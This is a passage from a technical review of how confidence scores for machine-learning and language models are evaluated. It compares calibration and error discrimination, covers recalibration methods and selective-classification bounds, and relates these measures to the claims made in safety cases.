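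Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. In a common technique, a model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. To improve it, they gave more weight to answers in which the model has more confidence. This works only if correct answers tend to receive more confidence than wrong answers *to the same question*, so they paired correct and wrong answers to each question and measured how often the correct one received more confidence. They call this measure within-question discrimination, and guessing would score 50% on it.

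They compared four signals on nine models and four sets of reasoning problems. Two were ratings the model stated, one either 0 or 1 and the other from 0 to 100. The third was the average word probability of the response. The fourth, called P(True), was the probability the model gave to the rating 1 when asked to choose between 0 and 1. The ECE and Brier score in the table were calculated after temperature scaling. The last column shows how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed, with ten answers per question, to match the accuracy of an ordinary vote.

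| Signal | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average word probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |

The 0-or-1 rating had by far the best calibration and was the least useful for the vote. Its discrimination of 52.2% is barely above chance, assuming that tied pairs count as half. (The published formula gives ties no credit, but a rating with two levels must produce many ties, and 52.2% would then imply a much more useful signal than the vote results indicate.)

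Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that ordinary measures of confidence predict success in this task poorly. In their results, ECE is a worse guide than the Brier score, which ranked the 0-or-1 rating third out of four. Since the rating had almost no calibration error, its Brier score must reflect low resolution. The Brier score still failed to rank P(True) first, partly because it compares answers to different questions as well as answers to the same one.

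Discrimination can also deteriorate in a new setting even when calibration error does not increase. Brom cites a 2026 study of Jev, a commercial typed decision model, on regional languages of Indonesia. The calibration error did not grow, but the model became worse at ranking its own errors. Both measures worsened for the Eternis forecaster on a set of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The AUROC of its stated probabilities fell from 0.758 to 0.587, and their ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.178. A developer who monitored only ECE would have missed the decline in Jev's discrimination.

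### Accuracy, bins and repeated values

ECE depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from errors. Suppose several models give 95% confidence for nearly every answer. One that is right 95% of the time has an ECE close to zero, and one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of about 0.35. Both have an AUROC near 0.5, because almost all their scores tie. Among such models, ECE would mostly measure accuracy, and would correlate with AUROC only if the more accurate models also discriminated better.

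The Eternis forecaster behaved similarly. When Sarfati and colleagues varied the randomness of its answers, its average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37% over most of the range. This gap of 0.13 accounts for most of the ECE, which was between 0.110 and 0.150. Subtracting a constant from every probability would have removed much of that error without changing the ranking.

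A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate its calibration or discrimination. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a study of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the leading models but among the best at expressing uncertainty with all three signals.

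The way researchers select the test answers can also create a correlation. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.760 between a model's accuracy and its ECE, and conclude that more accurate models tend to be less well calibrated. But they balanced their data so that half of the answers were wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE on the balanced set would be 0.40 because only half of its answers there are right. A calibrated model with 60% accuracy that always states 60% would have an ECE of 0.10. Perfectly calibrated models could therefore produce the pattern that Li and colleagues observed. Their correlation between ECE and AUROC is hard to interpret for the same reason.

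Differences in binning add noise. Tao and colleagues used 10 bins, Li and colleagues used 20, and Sarfati and colleagues used 10 for forecasts and 15 for mathematics. Binning can make the error of a continuous score look too small, according to earlier work that Brom cites. Chance makes the error look too large, sometimes by a lot in small tests. If a perfectly calibrated score spread 580 independent answers evenly over 15 bins, its ECE would average about 0.05. The mathematics probe with an ECE of 0.083 may therefore be better calibrated than it looks. Such random error also weakens the correlation between any two measures, so some of the weak correlations may understate the true relation.

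Recalibration can also hide a relation between calibration and discrimination, because it can remove most of the variation in ECE. Across the four datasets that Yu and colleagues tested, the recalibrated ECEs have a range of only 0.021, while the AUROCs have a range of 0.134. With so little variation in ECE, a relation would probably not be visible even if well-calibrated raw scores tended to discriminate better.

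### Mixing easy and hard tasks

An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark includes many pairs in which the wrong output answers a hard question and the correct output answers an easy one. A score can rank those pairs correctly by tracking how hard the questions are.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It states 95% confidence for every easy question and 5% for every hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, its AUROC is 0.95 overall. Within either group, the AUROC is 0.5, because the model states the same confidence for every question in the group.

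The usefulness of this score depends on which outputs the safety function receives. If it receives the mixture and rejects every answer to a hard question, it catches 95% of the errors and rejects only 5% of the correct answers, which is an excellent result. If an operator uses the system only for hard questions, the same score cannot separate the few correct answers from the errors. The benchmark's AUROC of 0.95 would then be badly misleading, even though the ECE would remain zero.

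The forecasting data contain a milder version of this mixture. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. If the two rates are 90% and 30% and overall accuracy is 37%, about 12% of the forecasts had the answer in their articles. A score that only separated these forecasts from the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.63. If the model's confidence reflects whether the articles contain the answer, that could account for about half of the gap between 0.5 and the measured 0.76.

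Mixing tasks can also lower the AUROC. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to correct answers and 80% to wrong ones in law, but 70% and 60% in mathematics. Its AUROC is 1 within each subject. If these four groups of answers are the same size, the combined AUROC is 0.75, because the wrong answers in law have higher scores than the correct answers in mathematics. Calibrating the scores separately in each subject would raise the combined AUROC to 1. A model can thus discriminate less well on a mixed benchmark because it is miscalibrated by different amounts in different subjects, and some correlation between calibration and discrimination would then be genuine.

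Separate results for each type of task would show which of these effects is occurring. Tao and colleagues report AUROCs by subject for the hedging signal, and these are on average more than 10% higher for subjects such as mathematics and physics than for subjects such as law and history. But nearly all the paired figures in these studies are averages over a whole benchmark, and the benchmarks consist of questions with short, checkable answers. The figures provide little evidence about systems that write long reports or carry out tasks in many steps, where it is often unclear what counts as a single error.

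## Whether recalibration can improve discrimination

People who put discrimination first often argue that calibration is easier to repair. A developer can use a sample of checked outputs to turn score C's probabilities into B's, but no such correction helps the constant score A. The argument is mostly right, but it can fail when the correction uses information about the output that the original score left out.

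### Corrections that keep the order

Platt scaling normally applies a strictly increasing function to every error probability, and so does temperature scaling when there are only two classes. This keeps the outputs in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. A safety function that rejects a fixed number of outputs therefore rejects the same ones before and after recalibration.

Even when recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, it can improve decisions if the operator sets the threshold at a fixed probability, such as 0.05, because that threshold then falls at a better point in the ranking.

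### Ties and swaps

Binning can discard part of a score's ranking. Suppose a score splits B's upper group into two halves of 1,000 outputs, with error probabilities of 0.24 and 0.60 that match the observed rates. Putting both halves in one bin replaces the two values with 0.42. The score is perfectly calibrated before and after, but its AUROC falls from 0.876 to 0.856. If the safety function can reject only 1,000 outputs, it catches 600 errors before binning. After binning, it has to choose at random among 2,000 tied outputs and catches 420 errors on average. Isotonic regression also creates ties wherever it pools neighbouring values.

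Histogram binning can reverse the order of forecasts, because the observed rates need not rise from one bin to the next. This improves discrimination if the original order was wrong. For example, if a system swaps B's two labels, its AUROC is 0.144, and replacing each label with the observed rate restores it to 0.856. The swapped labels already separated the two groups, so recalibration only had to reverse their order.

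Temperature scaling can reorder outputs when there are more than two classes. A neural network computes a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ first. If class $j$'s logit is $d_j$ below the highest one, the confidence in the chosen class is

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes. For one output, both rival logits are 1 below the highest. For the other, one rival is 0.1 below and the second is 3 below. At $T=1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first output ranks higher. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the second ranks higher.

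The fact that two outputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures doesn't show that such swaps are very rare, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that it does. In their own example, the confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.7, but the second output ranks higher at every temperature above that. We can only find out how many pairs swap in practice by measuring.

The measured effects are small. Rabanser and Papernot cite two 2023 studies in which temperature scaling slightly improved AUROC. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that error detection got slightly worse when they chose the temperature on validation data. Even when they chose it on the test data, which should favor the method, the improvement was negligible.

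Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust the logits of different classes differently, so they can reorder outputs more freely. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) lists both methods, along with a form of binning, among the ways to improve a ranking. In a paper with Papernot, however, he advises against using either method or histogram binning for this purpose, citing a 2024 study in which all three consistently lowered AUROC.

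### The distance from a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot study selective classification, in which a system withholds the outputs it has least confidence in. Coverage, $c$, is the share of outputs that it accepts. If a share $a$ of all its outputs is correct, a system with a perfect order would accept every correct output before any error. Its accuracy on accepted outputs would be 1 up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from this ideal:

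$$\Delta(c)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-\mathrm{acc}(c),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the actual accuracy on the accepted outputs. At a coverage of 0.8, the gap is 0.10 for A, which accepts 8,000 outputs at random, and 0.02 for B. It is also 0.02 for C, with or without recalibration.

Rabanser and Papernot then propose an upper limit on the gap for a classifier $h$ that chooses between the labels 0 and 1. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the true label is 1, given the input, and let $\eta_h$ be the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. $A_c$ is the set of accepted inputs, and $A_c^*$ is the set of the same size with the highest values of $\eta_h$. The limit is the sum of three terms:

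$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}&=E\bigl[1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)\mid A_c\bigr],\\
\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}&=E\bigl[\,|\eta_h-\eta|\,\mid A_c\bigr],\\
\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}&=E[\eta_h\mid A_c^*]-E[\eta_h\mid A_c].
\end{aligned}$$

The Bayes term is the error rate that would remain with the best possible answers. The approximation term is meant to measure how far the classifier falls short of those answers. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. For measured gaps, there is also an allowance for sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, and another for imperfect training and changed data.

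The three-term limit does not hold as stated. Suppose that every input has label 1 with probability 0.1 and the classifier always answers 1, so it is right 10% of the time. At a coverage of 0.1, the perfect order would have an accuracy of 1 and the classifier has an accuracy of 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The Bayes term is 0.1. The other two terms are zero, because $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$ and every input is equally likely to get a correct answer. The limit is therefore 0.1, which is smaller than the gap it is supposed to bound.

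The fault is mainly in the approximation term. It is zero whenever the classifier outputs 1, however bad that output is, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the classifier outputs 0 and is certain to be right. One natural repair is to replace it with $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$, the difference between the best possible chance of being right and the classifier's own. The Bayes term and the repaired term then add up to the error rate among accepted outputs. The gap cannot exceed that error rate, so the limit holds even without the ranking term.

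A more informative split follows directly from the definitions:

$$\Delta(c)=\Bigl(\min\!\left(1,\tfrac{a}{c}\right)-E[\eta_h\mid A_c^*]\Bigr)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c).$$

The bracket is the part of the gap that would remain even if the system ranked its outputs by their true chance of being correct. Suppose B's two groups capture everything that can be learned about errors from the inputs. Then, at a coverage of 0.8, no ranking could remove 0.02 of A's 0.10 gap, and the other 0.08 is ranking error. B has no ranking error, so its gap is 0.02.

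Rabanser and Papernot also remark that order-preserving recalibration lowers the approximation term and leaves the ranking term unchanged, but it can lower neither term under their own definitions. The approximation term depends on the classifier's answers, the true probabilities and the accepted set, and order-preserving recalibration changes none of them. Their main conclusion still holds after these corrections because it depends only on the definition of the gap. If the system accepts the same outputs as before, its accuracy on them is the same.

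### Temperature scaling against ensembles

To test the conclusion, Rabanser and Papernot trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared four confidence scores. The first, the baseline, is the probability of the chosen class. The second is that probability after temperature scaling. The third comes from self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions. The fourth comes from a deep ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks. The table shows the total gap and the ECE for each, from Rabanser's thesis. The total gap is the area between the actual and ideal accuracy over all coverage levels.

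| Confidence score | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

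In the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training gave that network a smaller gap but left it badly calibrated. The ensembles had the smallest gap for every network, 16% to 24% below the baseline.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's answers, so its accuracy is the same as the baseline's and any difference between their gaps comes from ranking. The other two methods do change the answers, and the gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a system with accuracy $a$ accepts its outputs in random order, the total gap is $-a\ln a$, which is 0.095 at an accuracy of 90% and 0.049 at 95%. A more accurate system can therefore have a smaller gap without ranking its outputs any better, which may explain some of the ensembles' advantage.

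The effect also appears in language models. Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the total gap from 0.107 to 0.082. But the total gap rose slightly as a share of the gap for a random order, from 35% to 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, that share was about 35% for both models. The larger model's higher accuracy is enough to explain its smaller gap.

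### Training for calibration

Methods that act during training change the network itself, so they can improve or worsen the order of its outputs. Zhu and colleagues tested several that others had recommended for calibration. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. CS-KD discourages different predictions for images of the same class, and an L1 penalty discourages large logits. The table gives the AUROC for detecting a 110-layer network's errors, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-10 is a similar set of photographs in ten classes.

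| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.908 | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.840 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.827 |

None of the methods discriminated better than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, but it also lowered the AUROC by 0.038. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

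They trace the harm to correct answers that become underconfident. Label smoothing lowered the confidence of correct answers so much that it overlapped more with the confidence of errors. They also found that mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but worsened the ECE on correct answers alone. This is weaker evidence of harm than the greater overlap. Accuracy among correct answers is always 1, so their ECE is one minus their average confidence, and any method that reduces overconfidence by lowering confidence on all answers will raise it. Temperature scaling does this with almost no effect on the ranking.

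Their results also vary by method, dataset and metric, which limits how far they generalise. Focal loss cut the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.041 to 0.016 with almost no drop in AUROC. The drops in AUROC were mostly smaller on CIFAR-100. A single AUROC also does not show differences along the curve. On CIFAR-10, mixup had a lower false positive rate at 95% true positive rate than ordinary training (41% against 45%), despite its lower AUROC.

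Mixup also made the network more accurate, which matters to an operator. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all coverage levels, for three of the four networks tested, compared with ordinary training. The average fell from 7.7% to 7.1% for ConvMixer, but the other two improvements were smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, this average was higher with mixup for all four networks.

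In Rabanser and Papernot's results, self-adaptive training improved both calibration and the gap. Training for better confidence can therefore help with both, but a lower ECE doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to methods for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes. Many of these methods also made errors harder to detect. The researchers report that overfitting during training can make a network worse at detecting its own errors. Their remedy is to look for flat minima, solutions where small changes to the network's parameters have little effect on its answers. They argue that such solutions leave a wider gap between the network's confidence in correct answers and its confidence in wrong ones.

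### Refine first, calibrate later

If developers can repair calibration after training, perhaps they should ignore it during training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose ignoring it when deciding when to stop. Developers usually measure the network's loss on validation data with a proper score after each pass through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest loss. That loss is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement, which may reach their minimums at different times.

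Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a calibration error of 0.004 and a refinement of 0.070 after ten passes, and a calibration error of 0.015 and a refinement of 0.062 after twenty. The total loss is 0.074 after ten passes and 0.077 after twenty, so ordinary early stopping keeps the first version. Recalibration could then lower that version's loss to 0.070 at best, whereas it could lower the second version's loss to 0.062.

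Berta and colleagues define refinement as the lowest loss that any later correction of the stated probabilities could achieve. The rest of the loss is calibration error, as in Siegert's comparison of the issued and recalibrated forecasts. Nobody can search over every correction, so Berta and colleagues fit a temperature after each pass and use the remaining loss to estimate refinement. They keep the version with the lowest estimate and recalibrate it at the end.

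For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different points in training, and ordinary early stopping selected a version of the network that minimised neither. Berta and colleagues report that their procedure gave a lower test loss across several architectures and kinds of data. They also prove, for a simplified model based on logistic regression, that calibration and refinement are best at different strengths of regularisation (the penalty on large coefficients).

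In this estimate, any miscalibration that a single temperature can't correct wrongly counts as poor refinement. The loss also measures how well the network predicts the class, not how well its confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. A lower loss may come from better answers, better error detection, or both, so a developer who wants a safety function would still have to measure error detection directly.

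### Unlike cases with the same score

Refinement itself has two parts. Irreducible loss is what would remain if the system stated the true error probability for every input. Grouping loss arises when the system gives the same score to inputs with different error probabilities. Let $e$ be the true error probability of an output given its input, and let $r$ be the error rate among all outputs with the same score. Within each such group, the average of $e(1-e)$ is $r(1-r)$ minus the variance of $e$. Averaging over groups gives, for the Brier score,

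$$\underbrace{E[r(1-r)]}_{\text{refinement}}=\underbrace{E[e(1-e)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}+\underbrace{E[(e-r)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}.$$

Assume again that B's two groups capture everything the inputs reveal about errors, so $e$ is 0.02 for 8,000 outputs and 0.42 for 2,000.

| Score | Reliability term | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 | 0.0900 |
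| B | 0 | 0 | 0.0644 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0292 | 0 | 0.0644 | 0.0936 |

A and C both do worse than B. C sorts the outputs into the right groups but gives those groups the wrong probabilities. A gives every output the same probability, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish the 8,000 outputs that are rarely wrong from the 2,000 that are wrong 42% of the time.

No correction of A's stated probability can recover that loss, because outputs with the same score get the same corrected probability and the two groups stay mixed. A correction can increase the grouping loss if it merges groups that the score had kept apart. In the earlier example, putting the outputs with error rates of 0.24 and 0.60 in one bin added 0.0065 to it. Reversing a score that ranks outputs backwards can raise the AUROC, but it does not change the grouping loss.

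To reduce the grouping loss, the developer has to use information about the case that the score doesn't contain. Temperature scaling with many classes does this in a small way, because it uses the rival logits as well as the top probability. A deep ensemble adds the answers of other networks. Sarfati and colleagues' probes use a language model's internal activations. In the traffic-sign study, the new uncertainty wrapper used the agreement among successive readings. Even the subject of a question can be enough, as in the earlier example of law and mathematics questions.

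How much error is irreducible depends on the information in the input. If the system could look up the answer in a reliable source, some errors that nobody could predict from the question alone would become predictable. The split between reducible and irreducible error is also hard to measure, because an evaluator can observe whether an output was wrong but not how probable the error was.

### Calibration within subgroups

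A stricter calibration requirement would expose A's fault. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires the stated probabilities to match the outcomes within many subgroups of cases as well as overall. As with strong calibration, A fails if B's groups are among the subgroups. One way to measure the violation is

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\max_{w}\,\bigl|E[(y-p)\,w(x)]\bigr|,$$

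where $p$ is the stated error probability, $y$ is 1 for an error, and each weighting function $w$ takes values between −1 and 1 and picks out some set of cases. For A, the worst choice is 1 on the upper group and −1 on the lower one, which gives 0.128.

Multicalibration is closely related to loss prediction, in which a second model predicts the first model's errors. The second model's advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the first model's own error probabilities. If the second model outputs the true error probabilities, its advantage is $E[(p-e)^2]$, which equals the reliability term plus the grouping loss. If $w$ can use all the same information, this advantage is at most the multicalibration error, and the multicalibration error is at most the square root of the advantage. For A, the advantage is 0.0256, the multicalibration error is 0.128, and the square root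 of the advantage is 0.16. Rabanser and Papernot adapt a 2025 theorem by Gollakota and colleagues that gives similar limits for restricted families of second models.

If no second model can beat the stated probabilities, the ranking must be close to the best that the available information allows. Rabanser and Papernot give a numerical version of this, that the ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Adv}}$, where Adv is the largest advantage. Their proof drops a division by the coverage. Suppose 1% of outputs are always wrong and have a stated error probability of 0, while the rest are never wrong and have one of 0.001. At a coverage of 1%, the system accepts only errors, so the ranking error is 1. The advantage is about 0.01, and the published limit is 0.14. With the division restored, the limit is

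$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Adv}}{c}},$$

so a small advantage says little about a system that accepts only a few of its outputs.

Conversely, a large advantage does not prove that the ranking is poor. A second model could gain 0.0292 over C by correcting C's probabilities, even though C's ranking is as good as B's. A developer who wants to use loss prediction to test ranking should therefore recalibrate first, so that any remaining advantage comes from grouping loss.

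Rabanser and Papernot's own experiment partly does this. They trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features and tracked how the network's advantage over the classifier changed during training. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew a lot for the baseline and for temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and deep ensembles. On photographs of 196 types of car, only the ensemble left the network little to gain. Since the advantage grew even with temperature scaling, miscalibration is probably not the whole explanation. But they plotted changes since the first pass through the data, so a method would also look good if the network's advantage started large and stayed large.

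Calibration within subgroups improves discrimination only if the subgroups differ in their error rates. If a developer checks ten languages and the system is wrong 10% of the time in each, A passes every check but still can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Chance again becomes a problem when the subgroups are very small. If 10,000 checked outputs are split evenly into 1,000 subgroups of ten, and the true error rate is 10%, the observed rate in each subgroup has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. A developer who recalibrated to those rates would mostly add noise to the ranking.

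## Which property each kind of safety claim needs

How much a developer should work on calibration or discrimination depends partly on what they have to prove. In many industries, the proof is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one for a machine-learning component. The developer starts with the hazards of the whole system, works out what the component must do to control them, and writes this as measurable requirements. Each requirement becomes a claim in the argument, and at least one test or formal proof must support it.

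Hawkins and colleagues also require the developer to report test results with measures that suit the requirements. In a note on monitoring a deployed system, they point out that some models can report their confidence in an output, but they don't specify there whether the confidence scores should be calibrated or only rank the outputs. In aviation, *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the technology company Daedalean, treats uncertainty estimation and its validation as part of safety assessment.

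Safety engineers also use "confidence" to mean how well the evidence justifies a claim, which is the subject of *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). In that sense, a developer can be highly confident that 10% of a system's outputs are wrong.

The five claims below concern the same 10,000 outputs as before, of which 1,000 are wrong. Score A gives every output an error probability of 0.10. Score B gives 0.02 to 8,000 outputs and 0.42 to the other 2,000, which match the actual error rates in the two groups. Score C gives 0.001 and 0.04 to the same two groups.

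### The overall error rate

A low enough error rate is necessary and sufficient for the claim that a component is wrong in at most a given share of its outputs, so the developer doesn't need a confidence score. The developer draws a random sample from the intended conditions of use, counts the errors and computes an upper bound on the error rate. With 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound is about 10.5%, so the sample supports a limit of 11% but not one of 10%, even though 10% of the sampled outputs are wrong. Very low limits require very large samples. To support a limit of one error in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 outputs without an error.

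A developer who averaged the stated error probabilities instead of checking outputs couldn't know whether to believe the result. The average is 10% for A and B, which is correct, but 0.9% for C.

Averages of a calibrated score can still help monitor the system later. In the earlier example of harder questions, B's average and the error rate both rise to 20%. Under label shift, however, B's average rises only to about 13% when 20% of the outputs are wrong.

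The developer also has to define what counts as an error. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, but a plain error rate counts both equally. Some of the component's errors don't matter. A pedestrian detector might miss somebody behind a parked car for a few frames, but the vehicle can retain the earlier detection.

### The error rate among accepted outputs

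Suppose the safety function rejects every output above a fixed threshold, and the claim is that at most 5% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. With B, the function accepts 8,000 outputs, of which 160 (2%) are wrong. The 95% upper bound is about 2.3%, so the claim holds. It also holds for C if the threshold lies between 0.001 and 0.04, because the function then accepts the same 8,000 outputs.

The function must separate errors from correct outputs well enough at the threshold in use. Suppose 10% of all outputs are wrong and at most 5% of accepted outputs may be wrong. By the formula from the case for discrimination, the share of errors the function accepts must then be at most 47% of the share of correct outputs it accepts. This ratio is 18% for B and C, and 100% for A.

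A high AUROC doesn't guarantee enough separation at a particular threshold. Suppose a score ranks 900 of the errors above every correct output but gives the other 100 errors the lowest error probabilities. Its AUROC is 0.90, which is better than B's. But the function always accepts those 100 errors first, so at least 1.1% of the accepted outputs are wrong at any threshold. Another score might put 5,000 correct outputs in a group with no errors and everything else in a single higher group. Its AUROC is only 0.78, but the function can accept those 5,000 outputs without accepting any errors. If the limit were 1%, only the second score could meet it.

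A threshold of 0.05 on a perfectly calibrated score would also support the claim, as the case for calibration showed, but a small overall calibration error can allow a much larger one among the accepted outputs. If the function accepts a share $c$ of the outputs and no bin straddles the threshold, the error rate among the accepted outputs can exceed their average stated probability by as much as $\mathrm{ECE}/c$. With an ECE of 0.02 and a fifth of the outputs accepted, the excess could be ten percentage points.

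A direct count avoids this problem, but some thresholds will look better on the sample than they really are, by chance. The developer must therefore fix the threshold before drawing the sample or use a method such as Learn then Test. The safety case also needs a claim about how many outputs the function accepts. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a component that performs too poorly overall may be safe but unfit for its purpose.

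Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a system that refers patients with retinal disease. Its developers varied the threshold for an urgent referral, drew the ROC curve and marked the point they considered an acceptable trade-off. They then compared the system with eight specialists on the same cases. The system classified an urgent case as routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. This evidence concerns the threshold that the developers would use. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend the area under the ROC curve for evaluating the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, but the area can't show that trade-off because it averages over the whole curve.

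A requirement can be ambiguous. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a medical system that must not outline the structures in a scan unless it is 99.5% certain. If "certain" refers to stated confidence, C meets the requirement on its lower group, where its stated confidence is 99.9%. But 2% of those outputs are wrong, four times the rate a doctor would expect from the requirement.

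Another of their examples is a factory in which a model inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a person. The requirement is that fewer than one product in 10,000 leaves the plant with a defect. The relevant error event is the model passing a defective product, since scrapping a sound one doesn't break the requirement. A score that is good at predicting the model's mistakes in general may be poor at predicting this kind.

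### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, made an early attempt to evaluate confidence scores in terms of such claims. They objected that earlier comparisons had mostly looked at calibration or unfamiliar inputs. In their view, wrong outputs with high confidence are the most dangerous because the safety function accepts them.

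They defined two rates, both as shares of *all* outputs. The remaining error rate is the share that the function accepts and that are wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it accepts and that are correct. With B, these rates are 1.6% and 78.4%. The remaining error rate is lower than the 2% in the previous claim because its denominator includes the rejected outputs. The difference grows as the function rejects more outputs, so a safety case must specify which rate it limits.

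Henne and colleagues compared five sources of confidence for image classifiers:

- the ordinary probability from the last layer (softmax)
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off
- deep ensembles, here of seven networks
- learned confidence, an extra output that the network trains to predict whether it will be right
- evidential deep learning, in which the network estimates how much evidence it has for each class

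They used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. For each method, they plotted the remaining accuracy against the remaining error at 200 thresholds.

Deep ensembles gave the best results on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2% if the operator tolerated a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. At that point the function accepts 77% of the outputs, and about 2.6% of those are wrong. It catches about 83% of the errors and rejects about 15% of the correct outputs, so it performs similarly to the invented score B.

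On MNIST, the remaining error rate could fall from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of accuracy. Henne and colleagues caution that the differences between methods on this dataset often amounted to only a few images. Evidential deep learning didn't work well enough on the traffic signs for them to include its results.

The scores with the best calibration didn't always reduce the remaining error most. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles had both the best calibration and the best trade-off, but learned confidence came second on the trade-off even though it often gave low confidence to correct outputs. Evidential deep learning was also far too underconfident, yet it did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which was well calibrated at high confidence. This is what one would expect if underconfidence leaves the ranking largely intact. However, the comparison wasn't entirely even, because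 learned confidence used a larger network than the other methods, on which it worked considerably better.

The plot, like the ROC curve, would be the same for B and C. But it also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which the ROC curve does not, so a method can improve its plot by making fewer errors. Both rates count all errors equally, although Henne and colleagues begin their argument with a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a static object.

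Weiss and Tonella (2022) take a similar view in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, a later comparison with four case studies. They call the safety function a supervisor and argue that a network's accuracy matters only while the supervisor lets the system operate. For this purpose, they require only that the uncertainty score rise strictly with the likelihood of an error. The scores must be in the right order, a requirement that A fails, but they can be any size. If B's two groups capture everything that the inputs reveal about errors, C meets the requirement as well as B does.

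### Probabilities in a risk calculation

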